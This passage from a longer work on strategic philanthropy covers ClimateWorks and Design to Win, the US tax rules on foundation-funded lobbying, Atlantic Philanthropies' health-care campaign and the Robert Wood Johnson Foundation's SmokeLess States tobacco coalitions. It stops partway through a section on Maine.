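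An emergent funder could promise each group $100,000 a year in operating support and hold the other $5 million in reserve. The groups and the foundation would meet every quarter, and after the election they might put $1.5 million into a rural campaign for state aid and $1 million into city ordinances, keeping the statewide deadline as a later goal. The meetings would take a lot of the ten directors' time. The approach also depends on who votes on the reserve. If the foundation alone decides, the groups will propose whatever they think it likes, so the foundation will in effect be running a strategic program.

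Directing grantees closely makes most sense when the groups already agree on the demand, winning it takes few steps, and the foundation's staff know the state well enough to notice when those steps are no longer workable. A foundation with one program officer on the other side of the country rarely knows the state that well, and it doesn't have the staff to rewrite plans every quarter either. If the groups are competent and have members to answer to, it would do better to give them long operating grants and pay separately for a coordinator the groups can hire and fire.

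## Writing one strategy for a whole field: Design to Win and climate philanthropy

In 2007 six foundations (Hewlett, Packard, Energy, Doris Duke, Joyce and Oak) commissioned Design to Win, a strategy for everyone who gave money to slow climate change. They and a few others then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Their biggest American campaign, for a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, failed in 2010, and people have argued ever since about how much the strategy contributed to the failure.

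### How the consultants chose what to fund

The foundations hired California Environmental Associates, a San Francisco consulting firm, which wrote *Design to Win* (2007). The firm started from a limit of 2 degrees Celsius of warming, beyond which many experts thought climate change would be dangerous. To stay below that limit, the world would have to cut its projected emissions for 2030 by at least 30 gigatons (billion metric tons), or about half. The team read the existing studies, consulted more than 150 experts and drew up a long list of possible interventions. It then used existing models to estimate how much each one would cost and how much it would cut emissions. The team concluded that existing technology could deliver about 25 of the 30 gigatons.

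That was still far more than foundations could work on, so the consultants applied three filters. They gave priority to preventing "lock-in," the building of things that will emit for decades, such as coal plants, inefficient offices and cities where everyone has to drive. They also looked at cost, and passed over many mid-priced improvements that companies would make anyway once they had to pay for their emissions. And they concentrated on the United States, the European Union, China and India, plus the tropical forests of the Amazon, Congo and Indonesia. The interventions that survived could cut about 11 gigatons a year. Here they are, sorted by the expected cut in the chosen regions:

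| Intervention | Possible cut worldwide in 2030 (gigatons) | Cut in the chosen regions (gigatons) | Grants needed per year ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon payments for keeping tropical forests | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10–20 |
| Efficient new buildings and appliances | 3.0 | 1.7 | 90–100 |
| Alternatives to coal power | 2.3 | 1.5 | 40–50 |
| Capturing and burying carbon from coal plants | 2.0 | 1.3 | 30–40 |
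| Steel, cement and other large emitters | 1.8 | 1.2 | 80–90 |
| More efficient vehicles | 1.3 | 0.7 | 30–40 |
| Cleaner vehicle fuels | 1.2 | 0.7 | 30–40 |
| Standard factory equipment, such as motors and boilers | 1.2 | 0.6 | 50–60 |
| Retrofits of existing buildings | 1.0 | 0.6 | 30–40 |
| Less driving | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40–50 |
| Early retirement of coal plants | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5–10 |

Three kinds of policy work had budgets but no separate estimates of the tons of emissions they would cut. The largest of these budgets was $60–70 million a year to get strict limits on emissions adopted. The whole list came to $525–660 million a year. The consultants therefore called for about $600 million a year on top of the roughly $210 million that foundations were already giving.

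A donor new to the subject could learn a lot from this table quickly. It also shows that the consultants considered more than cost per ton. Grants to reduce driving cost about thirty times as much per ton as grants for forests, but reducing driving stayed on the list because a city built around cars is hard to rebuild later.

The numbers were less reliable than they look, though. To show what grants could do, the consultants calculated the return on past ones, but they gave two different results for China's first fuel-efficiency standards for cars. One was 314 tons saved per dollar on grants of about $1 million, and the other was 97 tons per dollar on $2.5 million. Both calculations attribute the whole reduction to the grants, as if the Chinese government would otherwise have done nothing.

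The table also has no column for politics, which is a bigger gap. The consultants did consider politics, and dropped the idea of persuading China and India to cap their emissions because they thought it would be too hard. But for the United States and Europe, they wrote that "it's not a question of 'if' there will be a carbon price," only of when and how. They advised funders to educate voters and build broad coalitions, without estimating what that would cost or naming the groups those coalitions would need. Their twelve scientific advisers included a leading figure from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which became one of the main grantees, but nobody from a union, a church or a farm group.

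### ClimateWorks and its "Sudoku"

In 2008 Hewlett, Packard and McKnight set up the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan and committed more than $1.1 billion to it. Hewlett's $500 million was the largest grant it had ever made, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. Hal Harvey, who had helped oversee *Design to Win* for Hewlett, became chief executive. "We have the best data in the world on how to prevent climate change," he told the New York Times. He later regretted pushing strategic philanthropy.

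The consulting firm McKinsey received nearly $45 million, mainly for developing a more detailed strategy, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). *Design to Win* had budgeted about that much for a year of promoting alternatives to coal. The new strategy divided the work into a grid of six regions and five sectors, with an estimate of the possible emissions cuts in each square. Staff called it the "Sudoku." In the version printed in ClimateWorks' *2011 Annual Report*, the estimates total 32.8 gigatons in 2030, including 9.6 for China and 3.6 for the United States.

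The organizational structure followed the grid of regions and sectors. Each major region had its own foundation or program, which was staffed mostly by local political experts and made grants to local groups. In the United States this was the Energy Foundation, one of the six original sponsors. Each sector had a network of technical specialists whom any region could call on. One of these networks was Clasp, the appliance-standards group that Brest and Harvey wrote about.

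The regional and technical groups could work well together. The vehicle specialists had already analyzed fuel efficiency for American regulators, and they adapted the work for Europe. The European Climate Foundation used it to answer carmakers who claimed that better efficiency would cost too much. In mid-2012 the European Commission proposed a mandatory limit of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer for new cars. This is ClimateWorks's own account of its success, but a regulator writing a rule would plausibly find this kind of help useful.

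### Who got the grants

A shared plan affects groups that have never read it. Before 2007, an organizer whom Hewlett turned down could try Packard, where a program officer might see things differently. Once both foundations worked from the same list, the second application was likely to fail for the same reason as the first. Other funders could join by giving money to ClimateWorks or aligning their own grants with the plan. Edouard Morena, who has written a book on philanthropy and climate diplomacy, described the result to Inside Philanthropy as a closed network in which "you have to be validated by everyone, basically."

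American climate funders had worked like this on a smaller scale since 1991, when the Rockefeller Foundation, Pew and MacArthur set up the Energy Foundation to pool their grants. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet, 2018) reviews the arguments about the foundation. Grantees saved time because they could apply in one place. Critics said that the foundation's staff favored ideas that business liked, and that grantees who questioned the goals were warned about their funding. But when Delfin and Tang examined the grants in 2007, they found that money went to local activists as well as national centrist groups, and they thought the critics' claims were too sweeping.

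Nisbet then counted the grants made under *Design to Win*. Pielke (2011) quotes his totals for 2008 to 2010, which were 1,246 grants from nine foundations, worth about $368 million. More than half the money went to 25 groups, 14 of which were national leaders of the effort to pass the emissions bill, according to *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011), a summary of his report. Almost all of the 25 were professional national organizations that worked through law, policy analysis and negotiation in Washington. The Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and the Bipartisan Policy Center were among the largest recipients.

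Nisbet found little money for nuclear power, carbon capture, adapting to a warmer climate, public health or questions of fairness, and very few grants for local organizing. Some of these gaps came from the plan. Design to Win left adaptation out of its analysis, though it warned foundations not to neglect it, and it set nuclear power aside as "polarizing." But it ranked carbon capture fourth, with a budget of $30–40 million a year, and recommended broad coalitions. The funders' grants seem to have been narrower than their own strategy. This may be partly because the consultants wanted much of the work on carbon capture to happen in China and India.

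### Why the emissions bill failed

Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but Democratic leaders in the Senate gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote. Foundations and environmental groups had supported the legislation with a "well-funded, tightly managed campaign," according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*.

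The first argument afterwards was about money. In *Climate Shift*, his 2011 report, Nisbet claimed that environmentalists had at least matched their opponents. Pielke took this to mean the fight was between "two Goliaths." Grist reanalyzed Nisbet's data with the sociologist Robert Brulle in *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011). Brulle had reviewed the financial analysis for Nisbet and then withdrawn his name from the study. By their count, opponents outspent supporters 8 to 1 on lobbying and at least 4 to 1 on advertising in 2009, and 10 to 1 in independent election spending in 2010.

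The two sides were partly counting different things. *Climate Shift* adds up each organization's lobbying on all issues, so if a manufacturer backed the bill, even its spending on tax lobbying counts toward the supporters' total. Grist's ratios are closer to what might influence a senator. Foundation grants can't pay for donations to candidates, so even a very rich set of climate foundations could lose the contest for influence. Both sides also had interested backers. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?* points out that the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which funded Nisbet's later research, had given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that promotes nuclear power. Grist later received grants from Kresge, one of the foundations aligned with *Design to Win*.

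Other explanations have little to do with foundations. A minority can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in January 2010. Unemployment had reached 10 percent in October 2009, making it a bad time to propose raising energy prices. Yet the same Senate had passed health insurance reform in December 2009, despite high unemployment and the same angry opposition.

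The political scientist Theda Skocpol emphasizes that contrast in *Naming the Problem* (2013). In her account, the leaders of the big environmental groups negotiated a bargain with large companies and expected Congress to ratify it. They had few organized supporters in the states whose senators were undecided. Conservative groups and Tea Party activists had people there and used them to scare off the Republicans whose votes the bill needed. Skocpol wanted reformers to build "knit-together inside-outside links among many organizations," including some that ordinary citizens could join.

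Health reform is a useful but imperfect comparison. It was meant to insure millions of people, while a cap on emissions was meant mostly to prevent future harm. Several Democrats who voted for health reform came from states that mined coal or pumped oil, and a well-organized group of climate activists in West Virginia might still have lost to the coal industry. California offers some better evidence for Skocpol's argument. In November 2010, when unemployment there was even higher, voters rejected an oil-backed measure to suspend the state's climate law. Major funders had supported organizing in minority communities as part of the campaign against the measure. But defending a law is easier than passing one, and California is more receptive to climate policy than most of the country.

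Nisbet also reviews the criticism that funders relied too heavily on carbon pricing and renewable energy. On this view, more support for nuclear power and carbon capture would have given conservatives a reason to cooperate. The Senate's last version of the bill included support for nuclear power and offshore drilling, but its only Republican author, Lindsey Graham, had left the negotiations before his colleagues published it. That counts against the idea that the right mix of technologies would have saved the bill, although an offer at the end of a negotiation is a poor substitute for ten years of work with conservative groups.

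The bill might well have failed regardless of what the foundations funded. A fairer criticism is that they put so much into one deal in Washington that they had little strength in the states where it failed.

The same approach did better elsewhere. An outside review found that the ClimateWorks network had contributed to policies that would cut annual emissions by about 3 gigatons in 2020 if governments carried them out fully. Hewlett, the largest donor, commissioned that review, and "contributed" could describe a small role or a large one. Still, the successes in the 2011 annual report include fuel standards in the United States, diesel controls in Europe and efficiency programs in Chinese factories. In many such cases a fairly small number of officials could act on good technical advice, whereas a law in the US Senate needed votes from senators who were not persuaded by it.

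### ClimateWorks changes its job

Hewlett and Packard paid for a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks' first years, which Inside Philanthropy calls unusually candid. ClimateWorks had lacked a clear structure, failed to attract other funders, and not listened or collaborated enough. Its technical approach had not accounted for shifts in public attitudes or other outside events. Gayle Peterson, who wrote the study, called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust." In an interview for Devex's *Hewlett Foundation's outgoing chief reflects on social justice legacy*, Larry Kramer, who became Hewlett's president in 2012, attributed the failure to the founders' assumption that governments were ready to act on climate and "just needed technical assistance." The subject then became bitterly political in many countries.

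Under a new chief executive, Charlotte Pera, ClimateWorks largely stopped trying to align donors' money with one plan. Pera said the aim was no longer "to make sure everyone has exactly the same vision." In November 2012 about 20 people from the three founding foundations met at Hewlett's offices to decide what to do next. That meeting grew into the Funders Table, an informal group that had members from about 20 institutions by 2020. ClimateWorks built a database of who was funding what, brought donors together and looked for gaps, especially in work that crossed borders.

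ClimateWorks found some old practices harder to change. It kept funding its affiliated organizations because, Kramer explained, it thought they wouldn't share information otherwise. "That turned out not to be true," he said. In 2020, many of its largest grants still went to intermediaries with close ties to its founders.

After 2016 the funders also changed their target, from the largest possible emissions cuts by 2030 to net-zero emissions by 2050. Kramer recalled that "all sorts of things suddenly popped up" that they had been ignoring, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. The science had not changed much. Funders who rank everything by its effect in one year tend to leave out work whose benefits come later, and when a whole field uses the same ranking, few funders are left to notice what is missing.

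### Climate funding since 2010

Foundations responded to the criticism, though not always as the critics wanted. Nisbet's later study covers 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. More money went to states and cities, to low-income communities and to campaigns against fossil fuels. Nisbet counts $23.3 million for mobilizing the public on climate change, but $10 million went to the Nature Conservancy and $8 million to a campaign run by the big environmental groups. He writes that 20 organizations received more than half of all the money. The amounts he lists for them add up to $230 million, or about 41 percent, so giving may have spread out more than he suggests.

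In the same tables, grants for engaging people of color, religious communities, labor, conservatives and farmers came to about $9.4 million over the five years, less than 2 percent of the total. Outreach to conservatives and Republicans received about $1.2 million, and outreach to hunters, anglers and conservationists received $42,345. These figures understate spending on broadening the coalition, because Nisbet put each grant in only one category, and some of the $25.2 million for clean energy and retrofits in low-income housing probably won allies too. Even so, the field spent very little on winning allies in conservative states, although it had just lost a vote for lack of them.

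ClimateWorks estimates that foundations gave $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion for climate work in 2019, compared with the founding partners' $200 million a year in 2008. That increase was much larger than the extra $600 million *Design to Win* had called for. Nobody can say how much of it came from the report and how much from hotter summers and richer donors. *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2018 pledge by 29 foundations to give $4 billion over five years. Climate work still received less than 2 percent of philanthropic giving.

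Arguments over who decides have continued. After the 2016 election, many national foundations moved further from federal policy toward building movements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Urged to Stay Focused on Climate Change*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022) reports that by 2022 activists were demanding more of the money and more influence over it, and that environmental leaders of color were prominent among ClimateWorks' critics. ClimateWorks has since taken up adaptation, which *Design to Win* had left out.

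Hewlett still writes five-year plans. The "North Star" of the current one, *Global Climate Initiative Strategy 2024-2029* (2024), is carrying out the climate commitments that governments and others have already made. The plan pays more attention to politics than *Design to Win* did, mentioning inequality, polarization and declining trust in institutions, and in it Hewlett promises to work on the conditions that make change last. But it again depends on governments that want to act. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, and that July Congress cut back the tax credits for wind and solar power. American grantees now have far fewer federal commitments to carry out than when Hewlett wrote the plan.

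## What the law lets a foundation pay for

A private foundation in the United States owes a tax if it pays an environmental group to lobby senators for a bill, but not if it gives the group the same money as general support and the group decides to spend it on that lobbying. The foundations behind the failed emissions bill worked under this rule, as does almost any American foundation that wants to change a law.

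### What counts as lobbying

For tax purposes, lobbying is an attempt to influence legislation. Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, or an official who helps write legislation, that refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it. The legislation can be a proposal that is not yet a bill, so the law center in the lead-pipe coalition is lobbying if it asks a state senator to introduce a ten-year deadline for replacing the pipes. In a ballot campaign, the voters act as the legislature, so asking them to vote yes is also direct lobbying.

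An appeal to the public is grassroots lobbying if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act, for example by giving them a legislator's phone number or a postcard to send. A newspaper advertisement can praise the lead-pipe bill without being lobbying, as long as it doesn't encourage readers to act. But the IRS presumes that such an advertisement is lobbying if it runs in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill.

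The IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), which announced the final rules, called this standard "very lenient" and acknowledged that it left room for clear advocacy. A broader definition proposed in 1986 had drawn more than 10,000 written comments, while the narrower one that replaced it in 1988 drew fewer than 100.

### What does not count

A study can support a bill and still be "nonpartisan analysis" if it gives the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a pesticide study that backs a Senate bill to ban the pesticide and names undecided senators on the committee. The study is not lobbying, but it would be if it told readers to write to those senators. In another example, a foundation pays for two television programs,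 one on each side of a bill, but loses the exception for nonpartisan analysis because it airs one at 8 p.m. on a Thursday and the other at 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

Research can count as lobbying because of how it is later used. Suppose the law center writes a report on lead pipes mainly for its campaign, then mails it to 10,000 supporters with a letter urging them to call their legislators. The cost of the research counts as lobbying, along with the postage. If the center had first sent the report to newspapers and universities, as researchers normally do, only the mailing would count. In either case, a foundation's grant for the report usually doesn't count as lobbying, unless the foundation made the grant for lobbying or should have known that lobbying was the report's main purpose.

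A group may also give technical advice to a legislature, including its opinion of a bill, if a committee asks for it in writing. A phone call from one senator's office is not enough. A foundation may lobby in self-defense when a bill would affect its own existence, powers or tax status, but it may not use this exception to defend a public program it works on.

Courts and government agencies are not legislatures, so lawsuits and most comments on regulations do not count as lobbying. Caplin & Drysdale's *Private Foundation Grants to Public Charities* explains that meeting with a federal environmental official about proposed clean air rules is not lobbying, but asking the same official to testify to Congress for a clean air bill is. A foundation can therefore earmark money for the law center to sue a water company or press the state health agency for stricter tests. A foundation today could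 also fund a campaign like the NAACP's school cases.

### The tax on foundations and two ways to avoid it

Section 4945 of the U.S. Code treats money that a private foundation spends to influence legislation as a "taxable expenditure." The foundation owes a tax of 20 percent of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the payment can personally owe another 5 percent, up to $10,000. As of April 2026, a foundation that fails to correct the payment in time owes a further 100 percent. A $100,000 grant to hire a lobbyist for the lead-pipe bill would cost the foundation $20,000 in tax, or $120,000 if it didn't correct the payment in time.

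The simplest way to avoid the tax is to give a public charity general support without earmarking it for lobbying. The charity may then spend the whole grant on lobbying if it stays within its own limits. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* explains that the foundation usually still avoids the tax even if the charity lobbies so much that it loses its tax exemption, as long as the foundation does not control the charity. A foundation that starts a network of pediatricians and fills the network's board with its own trustees could lose this protection.

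An oral agreement also counts as earmarking, which is a problem for funders who like to direct their grantees. If the emergent funder and the lead-pipe groups agree at a quarterly meeting to spend $1.5 million of the reserve asking legislators for state aid to small towns, the foundation has earmarked a grant for lobbying. It would owe no tax if it had given the groups the money at the start and left the decision to them.

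The other option is a project grant no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. If the law center plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, one foundation can give up to $400,000. If it gives the full $500,000, the last $100,000 is taxable. To apply this limit to a multi-year grant, the foundation can divide the total equally among the years, even if it pays more in some years than in others.

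The foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason to doubt the budget. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a charity budgets half of a $100,000 project for lobbying but then spends $90,000 on lobbying. The foundation's first payment of $40,000 is not taxable, because the budget looked reasonable at the time. If the foundation learns of this and still pays another $40,000 the next year, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second payment is taxable.

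The limit applies to each foundation separately. The regulation adds together only grants "by the same private foundation," and none of its 14 examples of grants to charities that lobby involves two foundations. Under a literal reading, two foundations could each give the law center $250,000 and cover the whole $500,000, including the lobbying, without either owing tax. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023), a practical guide, says a private foundation can't be the project's only funder, but lists foundation grants among the sources that can cover the rest. The two foundations would still have to avoid agreeing that one of them is paying for the lobbying.

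Both routes apply only to grants to public charities. A foundation can fund a union or a tenants' league that is a 501(c)(4), but it has to restrict the grant to charitable work other than lobbying and check how the recipient spends it. This is why the league and the union in the lead-pipe coalition take their grants through charities.

### How much a charity may lobby

A public charity loses its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a "substantial part" of its activities. Nobody was sure how much that was, so in 1976 Congress offered charities another test, known as 501(h) after its place in the tax code. A charity chooses it by filing a one-page form. The limit then depends on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes each year, which leaves out some costs, such as managing an endowment. The scale in the U.S. Code, together with the $1 million ceiling in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying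 activity*, gives these limits:

| Yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Of which grassroots | Limit as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 17.5% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | $62,500 | 12.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9% |
| $100 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 1% |

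A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend $250,000 on lobbying, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5 percent of the remaining $500,000. The allowance reaches its $1 million ceiling at $17 million in spending, where 5 percent of the amount above $1.5 million is $775,000. A charity that goes over either limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it loses its exemption if it normally spends more than 150 percent of the limit.

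This test favors groups with volunteers because it counts only spending. If three hundred parents spend an unpaid day at the state capitol, their time doesn't count toward the limit. The Code of Federal Regulations also defines lobbying more leniently for some of a charity's messages to its own members. But churches and associations of churches can't choose 501(h), so the church federation in the lead-pipe coalition is still subject to the vague older test.

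The scale also favors several small charities over one large one. Ten charities with budgets of $500,000 each can spend a total of $1 million on lobbying, while a single charity with a budget of $5 million can spend only $400,000. Congress foresaw that organizations might split up to raise their limit, so affiliated charities share one. Two charities are affiliated if, for instance, the governing documents of one bind it to the other's positions on legislation. Under IRS rules, ties to the same 501(c)(4) can also make them affiliated. A coalition whose bylaws commit every member to a joint position should ask a lawyer whether its members would have to share a limit.

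Political Law Briefing (2026), a law firm's guide from June, gives the same scale. Congress has never adjusted it for inflation, though prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976. In 2025, the House passed a tax of up to 10 percent on the investment income of the largest foundations, but the Senate dropped it. That September, President Trump ordered the IRS commissioner to ensure that no tax-exempt organization was financing political violence, directly or indirectly. The order did not change the definition of lobbying, but it may make foundations more nervous about funding groups that protest.

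### Pairing a charity with a 501(c)(4)

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its limit can set up a separate 501(c)(4) organization. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has the Center for American Progress Action Fund. The two organizations need separate boards, books and bank accounts, though some people can sit on both boards. They can share an office and staff if each pays its share of the costs. Suppose the law center sets up an action fund, and the center's policy director, who earns $120,000, spends 30 percent of her time on the fund's work. She records her hours, and the fund pays the center $36,000 plus a share of her benefits and the rent. If the center paid these costs itself, it would be using tax-deductible gifts to subsidize the fund's lobbying.

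The fund can give money to the center fairly freely. Grants from the center to the fund can count as the center's own lobbying unless the center restricts them to a specific project that involves no lobbying. Election work can't be the fund's primary activity, and the center may never support or oppose a candidate. The anonymity of donors to such funds has become contentious in AI politics.

Some rich donors avoid the foundation rules by giving through a company. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as a limited liability company in 2015. Such a company can pay for lobbying, give to 501(c)(4)s and invest for profit, and it doesn't have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year or publish a list of its grants. But its owners get a tax deduction only when the company gives money to a charity, not when they put money into the company.

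England has no comparable tax on foundations. A grantmaking foundation there is an ordinary charity, and it may pay for a campaign to change the law if the campaign serves its charitable purpose, but it may never back a political party. Trustees have more freedom than their American counterparts, but the law doesn't specify how much they may spend on political work, so they have to judge for themselves when that work has become the foundation's reason for existing.

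### Atlantic Philanthropies and Health Care for America Now

Chuck Feeney based his foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, in Bermuda. In early 2008 it backed Health Care for America Now, a coalition that wanted Congress to extend health insurance to most Americans. The coalition organized in key congressional districts for nearly two years. Atlantic made another grant in December 2009, when the health care bill was in trouble. In *A Big Bet on Advocacy Helps to Make History on Health Care*, Atlantic's president, LaMarche, called the $25 million it had already given the largest advocacy grant ever made by a foundation.

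The coalition eventually had more than 1,000 member groups, but over half its money came from Atlantic. InfluenceWatch, a website run by critics of such funding, puts Atlantic's share at $27 million. The coalition's partners, which included large unions, gave $9 million. Other foundations gave a total of $6 million, and individuals gave another $6 million. About half of the spending went on advertising and other paid media.

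Philanthropy Roundtable's *27 Million to Pass Obamacare* attributes Atlantic's freedom to its base in Bermuda, beyond the federal limits on US foundations, but leaves out the fund that formally made the donation. According to Atlantic Philanthropies' *Health Care for America Now! Campaign*, the record of a $10 million grant in 2008, the formal donor was the Atlantic Advocacy Fund, a 501(c)(4) in Delaware. An American foundation could have set up a similar fund, but it couldn't have given it money for lobbying without paying the tax. On $25 million, the initial 20 percent tax alone would have been $5 million.

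It is unclear whether Atlantic's money made the difference in the Senate, where the health care law passed without a vote to spare. Atlantic's admirers and critics both give it a lot of credit, and both have reasons to exaggerate. But the health coalition did have the organized local supporters that Skocpol thought the emissions campaign lacked, and its main funder could pay for organizing, advertising and lobbying as parts of one campaign.

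Atlantic's work on immigration was much less successful. From 2004 to 2014 it gave $70.3 million to win legal status for immigrants who lacked it, mostly as money that groups could use for lobbying. It supported three successive national campaigns, but Congress passed none of the bills they wanted, which suggests that freedom to lobby isn't enough when one chamber is firmly opposed.

### How the rules affect who is in a coalition

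A foundation can earmark a grant for a study but not for lobbying, so a funder who wants to know exactly what its money will buy can more easily fund research. In the lead-pipe coalition, this favors the law center, which produces reports, over the tenants' league, which brings people to the statehouse. Such preferences can add up across a field, and the coalition might end up with excellent maps but nobody free to spend a week explaining them to legislators.

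Many foundations are more cautious than the law requires. In *Advocacy for Impact*, a history of Atlantic's campaigns, Brown (2018) observes that some avoid advocacy because they fear legal trouble or unwanted attention. Grantmakers In Health's *No More Half Measures* criticizes funders who rely only on research or on strengthening organizations. Some grant agreements forbid any use of the money for lobbying, although an unearmarked general support grant needs no such clause. A small charity that signs such an agreement may conclude that it shouldn't lobby at all.

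The law therefore only partly explains why foundations favor research. They could avoid most of the legal limits by giving general support. Trustees may be more comfortable funding a report than a fight over a bill.

When foundations won't pay for lobbying, another member of the coalition has to, as happened in the state tobacco coalitions. In the lead-pipe coalition, the union would probably pay, because it has dues to spend. The law center could then write the bill while the union decides which parts to lobby for, and the union might not choose the rent clause.

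Funding for lobbying can favor large national organizations over small local ones. *Advocacy, Politics, & Philanthropy* (Morariu, Athanasiades and Pankaj, 2016), a guide for other funders, reviews Atlantic's immigration grants. Atlantic's money went to organizations that had a 501(c)(4) or could set one up, and these were more often large national groups. A charity could legally accept the money without a 501(c)(4), but having one made a charity more attractive to funders. Some people in the field came to feel that Atlantic was strengthening national organizations at the expense of local ones. When Atlantic prepared to leave, it was unclear who would pay for the new 501(c)(4)s.

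A foundation could avoid much of this in the lead-pipe coalition by giving general support to the smaller charities as well as the law center, and by paying for a few hours of a lawyer's time so that each eligible charity can choose 501(h). A charity with a $500,000 budget could then spend up to $100,000 a year on lobbying for the bill. The tenants' league would still need individual donors or dues to pay for its own lobbying.

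## Building coalitions state by state: the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and tobacco

Between 1994 and 2004 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American funder of health work, paid for anti-smoking coalitions in 48 states through a program called SmokeLess States. Like any private foundation, it would have owed tax on money it gave them for lobbying, so it required them to raise that money elsewhere. Few foundations have built the same kind of coalition so many times, and the grants ended long enough ago to study which coalitions continued without them.

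The foundation had little experience with tobacco when it took up the subject in 1991. By 2009 it had invested nearly $700 million, according to *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft report by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation started with research, and in 1992 its trustees approved $5 million for studies of which policies reduce smoking. One of the first grants went to Frank Chaloupka, an economist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. Chaloupka recalls in *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research* (2009) that most people then assumed smokers were too addicted to respond to a tax. He found that higher prices reduced smoking among teenagers and young adults, which gave advocates a strong argument for raising cigarette taxes.

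### How the program worked

In 1993 the trustees authorized $10 million for state coalitions. The first grants went to 19 states the next year, and the trustees greatly enlarged the program in 1996 and 2000. Open Philanthropy quotes sources that put the total at $88 million, $99 million or $104 million, and $99 million is the usual figure.

Groups competed for the foundation's grants, which went mainly to organizations outside government. Sparks's *Advocacy as a Tobacco Control Strategy* reports that two federal programs also supported state coalitions in the 1990s, but through state health departments. The foundation's staff wanted coalitions that the tobacco industry could not easily influence, and a health department depends on a governor and a legislature that the industry can lobby. In 1994 the industry also got Congress to stop groups from using federal money to lobby state and local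 governments. The foundation's money didn't carry that restriction, but it had other limits.

The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association were central to the program, and many coalitions had their offices in one of these charities. Gerlach and Larkin wrote that the foundation encouraged its grantees to be activists. *RWJF $99 million grants to fund the American Lung Association* (2006), a post on a blog critical of the grants, reprints a summary of their chapter about the program.

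The three associations also had their own money, which helped with the lobbying problem. Each coalition had to find matching funds, which it could use to lobby. Suppose a coalition plans to spend $500,000 a year. The foundation gives $350,000, which pays for local organizers, a poll and advertisements about secondhand smoke. The cancer society and the lung association add $150,000, which pays for a lobbyist at the capitol and letters asking voters to call their senators. The grant covers only the non-lobbying budget, so the foundation owes no tax on it.

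A funder could copy this arrangement today, but it favors members with money. A nurses' group or a Black church could join such a coalition but would struggle to lead one.

The American Medical Association ran SmokeLess States for the foundation from a national office in Chicago, with staff in the regions. Hyde and Solomon, who worked for the program, counted 45 funded coalitions in 2002. Chaloupka briefed the coalitions on his research and worked with the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which the foundation and several health associations had launched in 1996, to estimate how a tax increase would affect revenue, smoking and deaths. A coalition in a small state therefore didn't need its own economist. The center kept doing this kind of work after SmokeLess States ended. In January 2005 it issued 50 press releases based on one model. It said a fully funded prevention program could keep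 19,870 children in Maine and 55,870 in Indiana from smoking.

The foundation gave the center $84 million over 11 years, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. A national office with that much money can also act before the rest of the movement agrees. In the 1990s the center joined negotiations with tobacco companies over a national settlement, although many advocates opposed any negotiation with the industry. The resulting agreement failed in the Senate, and a weaker one replaced it.

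### Narrowing the program to three goals

In its early years, SmokeLess States paid for education, treatment and policy work. In West Virginia, for example, a coalition trained teenagers to campaign against smoking among their peers. The trustees pushed the coalitions toward policy in 1996, and in 2000 the foundation restricted the program to three goals: higher cigarette taxes, more smoke-free workplaces and restaurants, and insurance coverage for help with quitting.

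*SmokeLess States*, a conference summary, gives the terms of the new phase, in which the foundation offered up to $44 million. Coalitions could apply for grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million lasting up to three years, depending on the size and likely effect of their projects. Groups that needed to build their capacity could ask for up to $200,000 for 12 months. The foundation reserved another $8 million for special opportunities, and coalitions that already had a grant could compete for it. This was a bit like an emergent funder's reserve, although the three goals were fixed.

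Narrowing the goals made the coalitions easier to help. The program office could give much the same advice about a cigarette tax in Ohio as in Oregon, and one state's law could serve as a model for another's. The foundation also had good evidence for what it asked for, which is probably the best reason a funder can have for overriding local preferences. But a coalition that mostly wanted to teach teenagers, or to help tobacco farmers grow something else, could no longer use the grant for that.

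### From application to law in Maine

Maine was one of the states where the program's goals became law. To get a grant, a coalition had to produce a practical plan for changing state or local rules on taxes, indoor smoking or insurance coverage, and find matching funds.

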